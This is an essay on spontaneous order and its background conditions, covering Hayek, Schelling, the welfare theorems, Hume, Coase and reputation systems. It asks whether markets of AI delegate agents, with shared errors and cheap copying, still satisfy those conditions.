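# The conditions that make decentralized order benign, and whether AI agent ecosystems meet them

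## Spontaneous order, and what makes one benign

A spontaneous order is a stable pattern that arises from many people's actions without anyone designing the whole. The usual examples are markets, languages and the common law, which English judges built up case by case. Philosophers and economists have studied such orders since the eighteenth century, mostly with admiration, because a market or a language coordinates more people than any planner could. But vendettas, financial panics and segregated neighbourhoods also arise without design. Whether a pattern is beneficial or harmful depends on the conditions under which people act. Writers on the subject often left those conditions unstated because their own societies already met them. AI systems that trade and negotiate on people's behalf may act under different conditions, so it is now worth identifying the ones these writers assumed.

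### Grown order and made order

Scholars still define spontaneous order with a phrase from the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson's *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767). Ferguson wrote that nations come upon their institutions blindly, and that those institutions are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He was arguing against the belief that societies owe their form to the foresight of some great legislator, and his phrase does not imply that the resulting institutions will be good.

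Two centuries later the economist Friedrich Hayek built a theory on it in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. For Hayek, a society has order to the extent that someone who knows one part of it can form expectations about the rest that will probably prove correct. Such order can come about in two ways. Somebody can arrange the parts, as a general draws up an army, which produces what Hayek called a *taxis*, or made order. Or the parts can adjust to one another while each follows certain rules, which produces a *cosmos*, or grown order. A made order serves its maker's purpose and can be only as complex as its maker can survey. A grown order can become more complex than that and has no purpose of its own, but anyone who relies on it gives up control over the details. Hayek compared it to a crystal, which a chemist cannot build by placing each atom but can produce by creating the conditions in which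 the atoms arrange themselves.

Language is an everyday example of spontaneous order. Nobody could have assigned meanings to sounds across a whole community before there was a language to do it in. The philosopher Elaine Sternberg (2025) argues in *Spontaneous Order* that individuals with something particular to communicate probably attached a meaning to a sound, and some of these pairings caught on. She describes the result as "the unintended coordination of intentional action", which is clearer than Ferguson's formula about where the intention lies, since speakers intend to communicate something without intending to make a language. A language keeps its structure for centuries, whereas the market, as Hayek (1981) observed in *Kinds of Order in Society*, has to form its order again every day.

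Gus diZerega (2025) does not accept these examples. In *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science*, he reserves the term "spontaneous order" for systems in which explicit rules, equal for all, generate one standardized signal of success, such as prices in a market or votes in a democracy. Language and common law have no such signal, and common law long treated slavery as lawful. On diZerega's usage, a spontaneous order always embodies liberal values. This usage is coherent, but it settles by definition much of the question of when undesigned orders turn out well, so the broader usage is better for studying that question.

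### Orderly is not the same as benign

The older vocabulary makes it easy to confuse undesigned order with beneficial order. In Greek, *kosmos* originally meant a right order in a state or community. In *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, Norman Barry summarizes the whole idea as the claim that most things "of general benefit" in a society come from forces beyond anyone's direct control. There is little doubt that some social patterns have no designer, but the claim that those patterns do people good needs its own evidence.

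Hayek conceded as much in several places. Regular behaviour need not produce order. If everyone followed the rule of killing strangers on sight, or of fleeing from them, conduct would be perfectly regular but cooperation would be impossible. The pursuit of income creates some pattern in society, but the pattern is beneficial only if people also follow rules about what they ought and ought not to do. Rules that grew up without a designer may also be "very bad". Case law is hard to reverse, Hayek wrote, because a judge who overturns a settled rule disappoints people who relied on it. For long periods, judges also came from the class of masters and landlords, and that class largely shaped the law governing their relations with servants and tenants. Hayek's remedy in such cases was deliberate legislation.

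Blood feuds show that a harmful pattern can be orderly. In *Feud narratives*, Mustafa and Young (2008) drew on 28 structured interviews from the Shala Valley in northern Albania, where a customary code, the *kanun*, sets out how retaliatory killings are carried out and who has the right to commit them. Elders pass the code on by word of mouth. People formed expectations around it, in Hayek's sense, and so they built houses with small windows to protect against attack. The communist state disarmed the population and outlawed revenge killing, which sharply reduced the number of feuds without ending them, and in the early 1990s old feuds revived over boundaries and water rights. Feuds deprived mountain farms of labour they badly needed and sometimes wiped out a family's male line. The code did not reliably contain the violence, and Mustafa and Young found that people often used rival readings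 of it to justify the next killing.

People may keep such a rule because the first to break it openly would face everyone else's disapproval. Cordasco and Bavetta (2015), in *Spontaneous Order*, take this explanation from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who discussed a Sicilian norm under which a man who "dishonoured" another's daughter or sister had to marry her or be killed. Money might have settled the matter and spared lives, but nobody thought of offering it because nobody would have accepted it. Even people who considered the norm useless complied. Cordasco and Bavetta complain that theories of spontaneous order look at where an order came from, when they should look at how it performs. An institution can survive for reasons that have nothing to do with serving anybody. Their example, taken from the economist Anthony de Jasay, is a prison that turns petty criminals into hardened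 ones and so keeps itself supplied with inmates.

According to the Global Initiative's *Blood feuds in Albania exploited by criminal groups*, feuding developed to protect families where there was no strong central state, and fear of retaliation was supposed to deter the first killing. It may have been an improvement on having no protection at all, but it is plainly no improvement on a working court. Judging an order therefore requires comparing it with something else, and the useful comparison is with alternatives that the people concerned could realistically have had.

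### Segregation that nobody asked for

Feuds involve hostility, but mild preferences can be enough to produce a result few would choose, as the economist Thomas Schelling showed in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He set out 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line. Each stands for a person who wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of the same kind as them. Dissatisfied people take turns moving to the nearest spot that meets this demand.

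At the start, 26 of the 70 stars and zeros were dissatisfied. After two rounds of moves, all were content, and the line had formed six solid blocks averaging about 12 members each. About 81.5% of neighbours were of the same kind, although nobody had asked for more than 50%. Regularly alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone. The moves led to blocks instead because each move affected others. When a star left a neighbourhood, it made that neighbourhood less acceptable to the remaining stars, and its arrival elsewhere made the new place more attractive to stars and less attractive to zeros.

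Schelling warned against assuming that an "unseen hand" had carried out some collective wish. People do not collectively want the lower incomes of a depression, or the bank failures that can follow when depositors rush to withdraw their money because others are doing so.

Schelling's model explains less than its fame suggests. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) notes that the model proves only that preferences alone could segregate a city, not that they did. *The Schelling Model* (2012) denies that the model has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Schelling himself allowed that individual choice might rank third in importance, behind organized discrimination and separation by income. The logical point still holds that people may not have gotten what they would have chosen together, even if nobody planned the outcome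 and nobody wishes to move.

### Three standards that can disagree

Whether Schelling's sorted line counts as a bad outcome depends on the standard. Economists usually begin with Pareto efficiency, which means that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. If the 70 people care only about not being outnumbered, the sorted line is efficient, since all of them are content. If they would also like some neighbours of the other kind, it is not efficient, because 30 of them have none and alternating the two kinds would supply some without leaving anyone outnumbered. The standard also matters in a version of Schelling's model on the platform *Eco3S* (2026), where average satisfaction rose from 60.16 to 66.87 but segregation rose too. The index of dissimilarity, roughly the share of a group that would have to move to produce an even mix, climbed from 0.29 to 0.74.

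Efficiency also doesn't measure who gets what. DiZerega notes that the American South before the Civil War had a free market in human beings, with willing buyers and sellers. Freeing the enslaved without compensating slaveholders would have made the slaveholders worse off, so it would not have been a Pareto improvement.

Hayek used a different standard, general benefit, by which such a market does fail. On this view, the best society is the one in which we would prefer to place our children if we knew that a lottery would decide their position. Someone sure of being born a landed aristocrat might like a society of great estates, but a lottery would probably make them an agricultural labourer.

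The third standard is the absence of catastrophe, meaning losses from which people cannot recover. This standard can conflict with both of the others, because an order may serve nearly everyone well in every ordinary year and still carry a small risk of collapse. If that risk is 1% a year, the chance of at least one collapse within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, but an observer would most likely see decades of good results first. Conversely, a poor and static village might provide little benefit but face little danger.

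None of the three is enough alone. A workable definition is that an order is benign if it leaves the people living under it better off than realistic alternatives would, with the risk of ruin counted as a harm. This definition is close to Hayek's lottery and leaves open how heavily to weigh rare disasters.

### When the participants are AI agents

The theory applies to software as well as people, because it requires only that the elements of an order behave in ways that rules can describe, whether or not they know those rules. Hayek illustrated this with iron filings, which form a pattern around a magnet.

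An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as buying, selling or negotiating, with little direct oversight. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. What the agent pursues may differ from what its principal wants, and this difference is called a delegation gap. For example, a traveller who asks for a cheap flight might get one that requires sleeping at the airport, because the agent minimized the fare and the traveller took some comfort for granted. An AI agent ecosystem is a large population of agents that are run by many parties and affect one another. It is multipolar if it has many independent centres of AI power and no dominant system or owner. Nobody designs the whole of a multipolar ecosystem, so any stable pattern it settles into will be a spontaneous order, which may be good or bad.

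In a small market on *Eco3S*, agents built on large language models traded an artificial asset that pays a fixed dividend *D* each period and expires after *T* periods. At time *t* the asset is worth the dividends still to come, *D* × (*T* − *t*), so its value falls steadily to zero. Some of the agents followed price momentum and others looked to value. They traded through a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when the two cross. The price rose from 1.58 to 4.60, an increase of 191%, while the asset was losing all its value. Every trade was voluntary and within the rules. Because the set-up included momentum traders from the start, the run shows that such agents can produce a bubble but gives little evidence of how often they would. Human traders also produced bubbles in the 1988 laboratory market that this design copies.

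Human societies and AI agent ecosystems get their common rules from different sources. According to Hayek, people follow some rules because their circumstances are alike (most have to earn a living), others because they share a culture, and others only because somebody enforces them. An AI agent does not have to earn a living. It learns its conventions in training, and the usual penalties fall on its principal if they fall on anyone. Each of these sources may have a substitute among AI agents, but we cannot assume that it does.

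### The conditions and their standing

Writers who defend spontaneous order sometimes name its background conditions. Sternberg lists enforceable private property, freedom of contract and exchange, the rule of law and a supportive moral code, and says that the free market "developed in a context that included" them. In an earlier essay for the website Econlib, Sternberg described nearly the same features as the environment that supports the market's optimality. These claims differ because a feature can be part of the context in which something grew without having helped it grow.

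The conditions below have different kinds of support. Some are assumptions of a theorem in welfare economics, which states that a competitive equilibrium, in which supply equals demand and every participant takes prices as given, is Pareto efficient. If an assumption fails, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, but the outcome may still be efficient, since the assumptions are sufficient and may not be necessary. Other conditions come from history, where scholars observe that prosperous market societies met them and partly credit them for that prosperity. This evidence is weaker because those societies had much else in common.

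A few conditions were present but largely unexamined. Before computers, human reaction time limited how fast any market could move, and nobody had much reason to ask whether markets needed that limit to work well. Hayek came closest when he remarked in passing that prices guide people so long as only a few facts change at a time within "a fairly constant framework".

No single author states the whole list. Its parts come from David Hume and Adam Smith, from Hayek, from the economist Albert Hirschman and the social scientist Herbert Simon, and from welfare economics. The last column gives each condition's standing before any closer test.

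| Condition | What it means | Chief source | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure property and enforceable rules | People keep what they own and can rely on promises | Hume | Premise of a theorem; historians also credit it |
| Freedom to leave | People can abandon a bad partner, firm or ruler | Hirschman | Historians credit it |
| Working price feedback | Prices carry information, and people respond to it | Hayek, welfare economics | Premise of a theorem, in an idealized form |
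| Selection by profit and loss | Ventures that waste resources shrink or close | Hayek | Historians credit it |
| Slow change of rules | Rules change gradually enough for people to adapt | Hayek | Historians credit it, on thinner evidence |
| Limited speed | Errors spread no faster than people can notice them | None | Merely present |
| Independent judgment | People do not all make the same mistake at once | Hayek, by implication | Premise of theorems about pooled votes; merely present in markets |
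| Trust | People mostly behave decently when nobody is checking | Smith, Hume | Historians credit it |
| Loose coupling | A failure in one part stays mostly in that part | Simon | Merely present, for the most part |

The conditions that were merely present deserve the most suspicion for AI agents, because nobody argued for them and so nobody is likely to notice if they are removed. But people can sometimes deliberately create a condition that once existed without anyone's effort. Hayek thought it at least conceivable that a spontaneous order could rest entirely on deliberately made rules. The order would still be spontaneous because its particular shape would depend on circumstances the rule-makers did not know.

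## The welfare theorems and the assumptions behind them

The first welfare theorem assumes, among other things, secure property and working price feedback. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put it into its modern form in the early 1950s. It is the closest economics has come to proving that an order nobody designed can serve people well. The proof takes only a few lines, and going through it shows where each assumption matters. One assumption, that people make their own choices, is so natural that economists seldom list it.

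### Two theorems and a short proof

Each person *i* starts with a bundle of goods ωᵢ and can trade at prices *p*. The cost of a bundle *x* is *p*·*x*, the sum of each quantity times its price. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone takes the prices as given and holds the bundle they like best among those they can afford, and the bundles add up to exactly the goods that exist. The first welfare theorem also requires people to be *locally nonsatiated*, which means that for any bundle, they would prefer some other bundle very close to it. Under these assumptions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

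To prove this, suppose some equilibrium were not efficient. Then another division of the same goods, giving each person a bundle *x*′ᵢ, would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

1. Anyone who prefers their new bundle could not have afforded it, since otherwise they would have bought it. For these people, *p*·*x*′ᵢ > *p*·ωᵢ.
2. Anyone who likes the new bundle just as much as the old one could not have bought it for less than their wealth. If they could, there would have been money left for a slightly different bundle that they liked better than the one they chose. For these people, *p*·*x*′ᵢ ≥ *p*·ωᵢ.
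3. Adding up over everyone, the new bundles cost more than the economy's total wealth.
4. But the new bundles contain the same goods at the same prices, so they cost exactly as much as the total wealth. This is a contradiction, so no such division exists.

In an economy with production, step 4 instead holds because firms have chosen their most profitable plans, so no other feasible output is worth more at the equilibrium prices.

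Efficiency ignores who gets what, so the first theorem is no help to someone who starts with almost nothing. According to the second welfare theorem, however, a suitable redistribution of what people own can make any Pareto-efficient allocation a competitive equilibrium, provided that preferences and production are convex (roughly, people prefer mixtures to extremes, and there are no economies of scale). In principle, then, a society can choose the distribution it wants through transfers and leave the rest to markets.

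### Where the proof needs its assumptions

Markets must be complete, meaning that everything people care about has a price, including delivery at a later date and insurance against every mishap. Otherwise the sum in step 3 leaves out something that affects welfare. There must also be no externalities. If a factory's smoke bothers its neighbours, an allocation with less smoke could be better for them without costing them anything, so step 1 fails.

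Price-taking matters because a seller who can move the price has a reason to hold goods back, even from buyers who would pay more than the goods cost to make. Step 2 requires nonsatiation because someone who has all they want may keep goods that others could use, and those goods are then wasted in equilibrium.

The remaining assumption, behind the words "they would have bought it", is that the person who chooses is also the person whose welfare counts. If somebody else does the shopping, they may pass over a better bundle that was affordable.

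These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Marginal Revolution's *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007) complains that people often misread the theorem's long list of requirements as proof that markets cannot work.

### Why meeting most of the conditions guarantees little

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that meeting more of the conditions does not always make a market do better, a result economists call the theory of the second best. As *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* summarizes the result, when a market violates two or more conditions, removing one violation may not help, and adding another may.

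Suppose a factory without competitors can sell *q* units at a price of 12 − *q*. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 6 worth of damage to the neighbours. The factory maximizes its profit by making 5 units, which gives a total benefit of 7.5 after costs and damage. Competitors would drive the price down to 2 and output up to 10, turning the total benefit into a loss of 10. Competition would remove one violation of the theorems' assumptions, the factory's market power, but double the harm from the other, the unpriced damage to the neighbours.

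*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the whole approach as an exercise in filling imaginary boxes. The complaint has some merit because the theory alone does not tell a regulator which violations to leave in place. But the theory does rule out judging a market by counting how many conditions it meets. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the best reachable state may still be the one nearest to the ideal, if we measure nearness in things that are good in themselves. Competition and complete markets are only means to such things.

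Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, showed how common such problems are. They asked whether a small tax could improve on a market equilibrium. A tax changes prices, which moves money between buyers and sellers, but their gains and losses cancel out. It also changes what people buy, but each person had already chosen their best bundle, so a small change leaves them almost as well off. If markets and information are complete, the tax has no other effects and therefore brings no improvement.

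Now suppose that buyers cannot tell good items from bad ones and know only the average quality on sale. The price affects who decides to sell, and so affects average quality. A price change therefore also affects buyers through quality, and this effect does not cancel. In Greenwald and Stiglitz's model of such a market, any small tax that raises average quality is beneficial. They concluded that economies with missing markets or imperfect information are not in general efficient, even compared with what a government facing the same limits could achieve. They took this to apply to practically all economies. They set aside whether a real government would find and pass the right tax.

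The hilltop comparison in their argument works only if everyone maximizes their own utility. If a delegate's aims differ slightly from its principal's, its choices leave the principal below maximum utility, where even a small change in price can help or hurt the principal.

### Delegates that make mistakes

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect AI agents to bring markets closer to the theorem's assumptions in one respect, since agents can compare prices and research products with little effort. But nobody can fully specify their preferences over everything they might buy, so an agent's choices will differ from its principal's wishes. Hadfield and Koh write that the principal may then get the wrong goods at given prices, and that the mistakes may also change prices so that they no longer reflect what people want. The price distortion disappears, they say, if markets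 are so large that no single buyer affects the price and if the mistakes average zero and are independent of one another.

A small example shows why these conditions matter. A owns one unit of good *x* and B owns one unit of good *y*. Both value a bundle at √(*xy*), so each spends half of their wealth on each good. If the price of *y* is 1 and the price of *x* is *p*, A's wealth is *p* and B's is 1, so A keeps 0.5 units of *x* and B buys 0.5/*p*. These amounts must add up to the one unit that exists, so *p* = 1 and each person ends up with half a unit of each good.

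Suppose both hand the task to AI delegates that overrate *x* and spend 60% of their principals' wealth on it. The market clears when 0.6 + 0.6/*p* = 1, so *p* rises to 1.5. If only A's delegate makes the mistake, the condition becomes 0.6 + 0.5/*p* = 1, and *p* is 1.25.

| Delegates | Price of *x* | A gets (*x*, *y*) | B gets (*x*, *y*) | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
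| Both overrate *x* | 1.5 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Only A's overrates *x* | 1.25 | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.548 | 0.447 |

When both delegates overrate *x*, the outcome is still efficient, because no trade could help either person without hurting the other. But B gets a fifth less than an accurate market would have provided, and A, who sells the overrated good, gets the difference. When only A's delegate errs, A and B miss some gains from trade. If A gave B 0.05 units of *x* for 0.05 units of *y*, their bundles would be worth 0.55 and 0.45, and both would be better off. This is a case of the second best, since repairing only B's delegate when both are faulty makes an efficient outcome inefficient, even though B benefits.

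Independent errors have a different effect in a market with a million people like A and a million like B. Suppose that half of each group's delegates spend 60% on *x* and the other half spend 40%. Total demand is the same as if all were accurate, so the price is 1, as Hadfield and Koh's argument implies. But someone whose delegate buys (0.6, 0.4) gets a bundle worth 0.490, about 2% less than the best available bundle, and could gain by trading with someone who holds (0.4, 0.6).

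But if all the delegates overrate *x*, the price is 1.5 no matter how many people take part. If one owner of *y* then got a perfect delegate, it would buy a third of a unit of *x* and half a unit of *y*, a bundle worth 0.408, compared with 0.4 from the faulty delegate. Nearly all of that person's loss comes from other people's delegates, so a better delegate hardly helps. It is also doubtful that their errors are independent when many agents run on similar models. In the simulated markets of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents tended to be wrong together on hard questions.

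For the shared mistake to be efficient, the supply of goods must also be fixed. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) gives the example of farmers who plant more wheat when its price rises. If the price rose only because buying agents overrated wheat, the farmers would grow too much of it. In an economy with production, a shared mistake therefore wastes resources as well as moving wealth between groups.

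Agents' mistakes can occasionally benefit the people the agents act for. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which the gap between choices and preferences lowers market prices, which may leave consumers better off overall despite the mistakes. This is another second-best result, because a perfectly competitive market would have no inflated price to lower.

Human shoppers make mistakes too, but these need not invalidate the first welfare theorem. In *Inattentive Economies*, Angeletos and Sastry (2024) let people decide how closely to follow prices, and count the effort this takes as part of their welfare. Someone who overpays a little to avoid an hour of comparing offers is then choosing sensibly. A version of the theorem still holds, provided that presenting prices more simply would not make them easier to follow. The same reasoning could apply to an AI delegate that makes mistakes,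 if its principal knows how often it errs and thinks the time saved is worth the errors. But the condition on prices is demanding. Angeletos and Sastry note that it conflicts with some behaviour seen in laboratories and in the field, and sellers often have an interest in making their prices hard to read.

### Sellers who adapt to the delegates

Sellers in the theorem take prices as given, but real sellers may set them with the habits of AI buyers in mind. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated a market where a language model could buy a subscription from one of two sellers or from neither. Each seller chose one of three markups and one of three ways to describe the same fees, some harder to decipher than others. Ning compared a buyer that had a calculator with one that was given the verified total cost of each offer. Across all combinations of the sellers' choices, weighted equally,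 the buyer with the calculator picked the best offer 84% of the time, and the buyer with the verified totals picked it 69% of the time.

Ning then considered only pricing patterns that neither seller would gain by abandoning. In the worst of these for consumers, the more accurate buyer produced a consumer surplus of 32.9 in the simulation's units, against 53.1 for the less accurate one. A buyer can make few mistakes overall but make them at the prices where sellers profit most from them. The ranking is uncertain, since the advantage of disclosing totals ranged from −13.3 to 33.8 when Ning resampled the scenarios and solved the game again. But the result shows that a test on a fixed list of offers cannot establish how good a buying agent will be for consumers once sellers respond to it.

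Prices can rise even if the AI agents that shop for people make no mistakes. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models three products of high, middle and low quality, two of which a platform hosts. Shoppers without AI compare the two hosted products and give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality. An AI agent considers all three products, knows the shopper's preferences exactly and picks the best one. If the platform hosts the high- and middle-quality products, unaided shoppers underrate the difference in quality, which keeps prices down. The agent values this difference fully, so the sellers can charge more for it, unless the low-quality product is a close enough substitute to limit their prices. The agent meets the welfare theorems' assumption that buyers choose according to their preferences, but the sellers can still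 influence prices, which violates the assumption that they take prices as given.

Principals may also have reason to distort their own agents. In the two-person example, A does better with a delegate that overrates *x* than with an accurate one, because the error raises the price of what A sells. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar danger in bargaining. If people can freely choose their agents' preferences, each may choose an agent that is reluctant to settle, and together they may destroy much of what they were bargaining over. In a very large market, the incentive to distort an agent disappears because one agent's demands no longer move the price.

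### Restating the theorem for AI delegates

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the first theorem for economies with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Before any trade takes place, each AI system receives one of four statuses:

- A *tool* has no welfare, and technology determines what it does.
- A *delegate* chooses on behalf of a principal, but its own welfare does not count.
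- An *agent*, in Perrier's narrower sense of the word, counts because it functions as a self-directed decision-maker.
- A *welfare subject* counts for moral reasons, such as being sentient.

An allocation that is efficient when only humans' welfare counts may be inefficient when some AI systems' welfare counts too, so it matters which systems are treated as having welfare and which as delegates. A shopping agent would normally be a delegate. Perrier does not claim that any existing system has welfare.

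Perrier also makes the delegation gap a formal quantity, *D* = *U* − *W*, where *U* is the delegate's objective and *W* is the principal's welfare, measured on the same scale. Let *z*\* be the best bundle the principal can afford, and let *z*† be the bundle the delegate buys. Since the delegate maximizes *U*, we know that *U*(*z*†) ≥ *U*(*z*\*). Substituting *W* + *D* for *U* and rearranging gives

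*W*(*z*\*) − *W*(*z*†) ≤ *D*(*z*†) − *D*(*z*\*).

The principal therefore loses at most the amount by which the delegate overrates its own choice relative to the best one. For the delegate that spent 60% on *x* at a price of 1, using logarithms of utility, *D* is 0.1 × ln(*x*/*y*). Perrier's bound is then 0.041, and the true loss is 0.020. But the bound holds prices fixed, so it does not cover the harm from price changes. When all the delegates overrated *x*, the resulting change in price reduced the welfare of *y*'s owners by about 18%.

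For the efficiency result to return, the gap must be zero or *internalized*. Internalizing it means charging for the delegate's choices so that whatever the delegate then prefers is also best for its principal. Perrier suggests doing this through liability, audits and disclosure of the delegate's reward model. Every right that affects welfare must have a price, an assigned owner or legal protection. The origin and quality of what people trade, and who is liable for it, must be verifiable and priced. Anyone who manipulates other people's beliefs or preferences must pay for it or be subject to rules about it. Price-taking and nonsatiation are still required. Under these conditions, the four-step proof works again, with rights added to the list of goods and each delegate's spending charged to its principal.

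These requirements extend the classical assumptions that there are no externalities and that markets are complete. A company might sell a cheap service while shaping its users' attention and tastes, and the market for the service would clear even though the users were worse off. If AI can forge certificates of authenticity, genuine and fraudulent goods may sell at the same price because their quality is hidden, a kind of problem that Greenwald and Stiglitz analysed. In an earlier version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case in which buyers cannot reliably distinguish useful machines from ones that mostly copy themselves.

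Nonsatiation can also fail in ordinary tasks. A delegate told to find any flight under $300 has no reason to keep looking once it finds one for $290, even though its principal would prefer one for $200.

Perrier's theorem proves that the old argument still works once institutions have dealt with each of these problems, but it does not show that institutions can do so. Setting the charge that internalizes the gap requires knowing a good deal about what the principal wants, and the gap exists largely because that is hard to specify. Perrier describes a failed condition as a loss of certification, which does not prove that the outcome is inefficient. For example, the two delegates that both overrated *x* still reached an efficient outcome, even though nobody had internalized their gap.

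In a companion paper, also titled *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) examines the second theorem and lists seven conditions that the standard method of prices and transfers needs to work in an economy with superintelligent AI. For instance, the loss of some rights may be impossible to make up for with any amount of goods, so a government would have to protect those rights directly. If someone altered people's preferences after the transfers but before trade began, people would no longer choose the planned equilibrium. And if an AI's choices in different contexts fit no single set of preferences, there would need to be a rule about which preferences count. Perrier shows that these conditions are necessary only for the standard method, so there may be another way to reach the same allocation.

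Transfers could correct the outcome in the two-person example. With both delegates overrating *x*, a payment from A to B worth a quarter of a unit of *y* would leave A and B each with half of both goods. But a government that saw only the market could not know that B was owed anything, because the price of *x* would also be 1.5 if people really valued *x* that much more than *y*.

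## Property and contract when the contracting party is an AI agent

The proof of the first welfare theorem assumes that people can get what they want from others only by buying it, which leaves out theft and broken promises to pay. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume explained how people come to trade instead. His explanation relies on facts about human beings that may not hold for AI agents.

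### From taking to trading

Hume thought that people have reason to take each other's possessions because possessions are scarce and keep their value when they change hands. Nobody can take another person's peace of mind, and someone who injures another's body gains no use of it. He thought people solve this problem through a convention under which each leaves the others' possessions alone as long as the others do the same. They can do this without promising anything, just as two people rowing a boat fall into a common stroke without an agreement. The convention gains strength as people experience the trouble that comes from breaking it.

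Insecure property rights harm more than the people whose property is taken. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of the merchants it prosecuted and used them to find more victims. Creditors could not recover loans from an imprisoned merchant, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

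Secure possession is enough for swapping goods on the spot, but many exchanges take time. Hume imagined two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and another whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer who gets help first has no reason to return it. The other foresees this, so neither helps and both lose part of their harvest. According to Hume, people who make a promise accept "the penalty of never being trusted again" if they break it.

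Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with numbers. If a buyer and a seller both perform, each gets 3. If only one performs, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If neither performs, each gets 1. Each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, so no trade takes place. Suppose instead that the victim can sue, and that damages and legal costs leave both parties with 2. Cheating then yields 2 where performing would yield 3, so both perform and nobody goes to court. A credible promise can work the same way elsewhere, as when a deposit guarantee stops a bank run.

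### Bargaining over rights

Once rights are secure, people can also trade the rights themselves. The economist Ronald Coase made this point in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose a workshop earns 60 a week by running a noisy machine, and the noise costs the clinic next door 100. If the clinic has a right to quiet, the workshop cannot afford to buy its consent. If the workshop has a right to make noise, the clinic can pay it 80 to stop, which leaves both better off. The machine stays off either way, and the law affects only who pays. Economists call this result the Coase theorem.

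The theorem requires clear rights and low bargaining costs. If negotiating costs 50 and a deal creates only 40 of value, the clinic will not pay the workshop to stop the machine. The machine runs whenever the workshop has the right to run it, so the law determines the outcome as well as the payment. If nobody knows who has the right, the two may spend their money on lawyers.

Even if AI agents make bargaining easy throughout society, as some writers hope, that would not establish who owns what or make anyone keep a deal. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, apply the idea of easier bargaining to copyright, where agents would negotiate licences for creators and users, though they also expect agents to miscoordinate, fight and collude.

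### Enforcement without a state

Traders can deter cheating without courts. In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders shipped goods around the Mediterranean and depended on agents in distant ports, who could easily have kept the proceeds, to sell them. The economic historian Avner Greif studied letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue and concluded that the merchants hired only within their own group, wrote to one another about agents' conduct, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

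A little arithmetic explains why this could work. Suppose an honest agent earns *w* more each season than they could elsewhere, and values next season's income at a fraction *δ* of this season's. Cheating brings a gain of *g* once but costs the agent all later seasons' premiums, so honesty pays if

*g* ≤ *δw*/(1 − *δ*).

If *w* is 10 and *δ* is 0.9, the threat of exclusion deters any theft worth less than 90.

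The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed Greif's account in 2012, arguing that the merchants also used courts and that the letters contain little evidence of collective boycotts. Greif defended his reading. The arithmetic holds in either case, but the dispute weakens the Maghribi traders as evidence that reputation alone was enough.

Writing letters about everyone's conduct is practical only in a fairly small group. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990) modelled a solution for strangers, based on the private judges who applied merchants' customary law at medieval fairs. Before a deal, a trader needs to consult only the judge, who charges a small fee to check whether the other party has an unpaid judgment. Only traders who have asked can complain if the other party cheats them. The judge can award damages but has no power to collect them. Offenders pay because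 the judge records anyone who refuses, and other traders then avoid doing business with them.

Communities have also enforced rules about property they share. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that users had managed for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody could send more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half the fine. The long-lasting systems Ostrom studied generally had clear rules about who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences.

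These arrangements all needed a way to identify people, some memory of how they had behaved, and something that an offender could lose.

| Arrangement | Identity | Memory of conduct | Something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghribi traders | Membership of a close community | Merchants' letters | Future work as an agent |
| Private judges at fairs | The trader's name | The judge's records | Future trades |
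| Ostrom's commons | Recognized right to use the resource | Monitors and neighbours | Fines and, eventually, access |

### What an AI agent can lose

A human trader has one body for life, but states still had to work to make people identifiable. Hadfield and Koh note that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE, partly to collect taxes, and that ancient Athens let only registered citizens own land or enforce contracts in court.

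Software has no such natural limit. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) lists the ability to copy AI agents perfectly, and to start or end them instantly, among the agents' commercial advantages. But the same abilities weaken the threat of exclusion. In the example above, suppose a cheat can return under a new name for a cost of 5 and get work on the same terms as before. Exclusion now deters only thefts worth less than 5, where it used to deter those worth up to 90. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that other traders can protect themselves by offering newcomers worse terms until they prove trustworthy, but honest newcomers then get the worse terms too.

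Copying also makes it unclear whom to exclude. If one of a thousand copies cheats, others could boycott that copy, every agent built on the same model, or the company that runs them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) treats deciding what counts as one AI system as a basic difficulty in giving such systems legal status.

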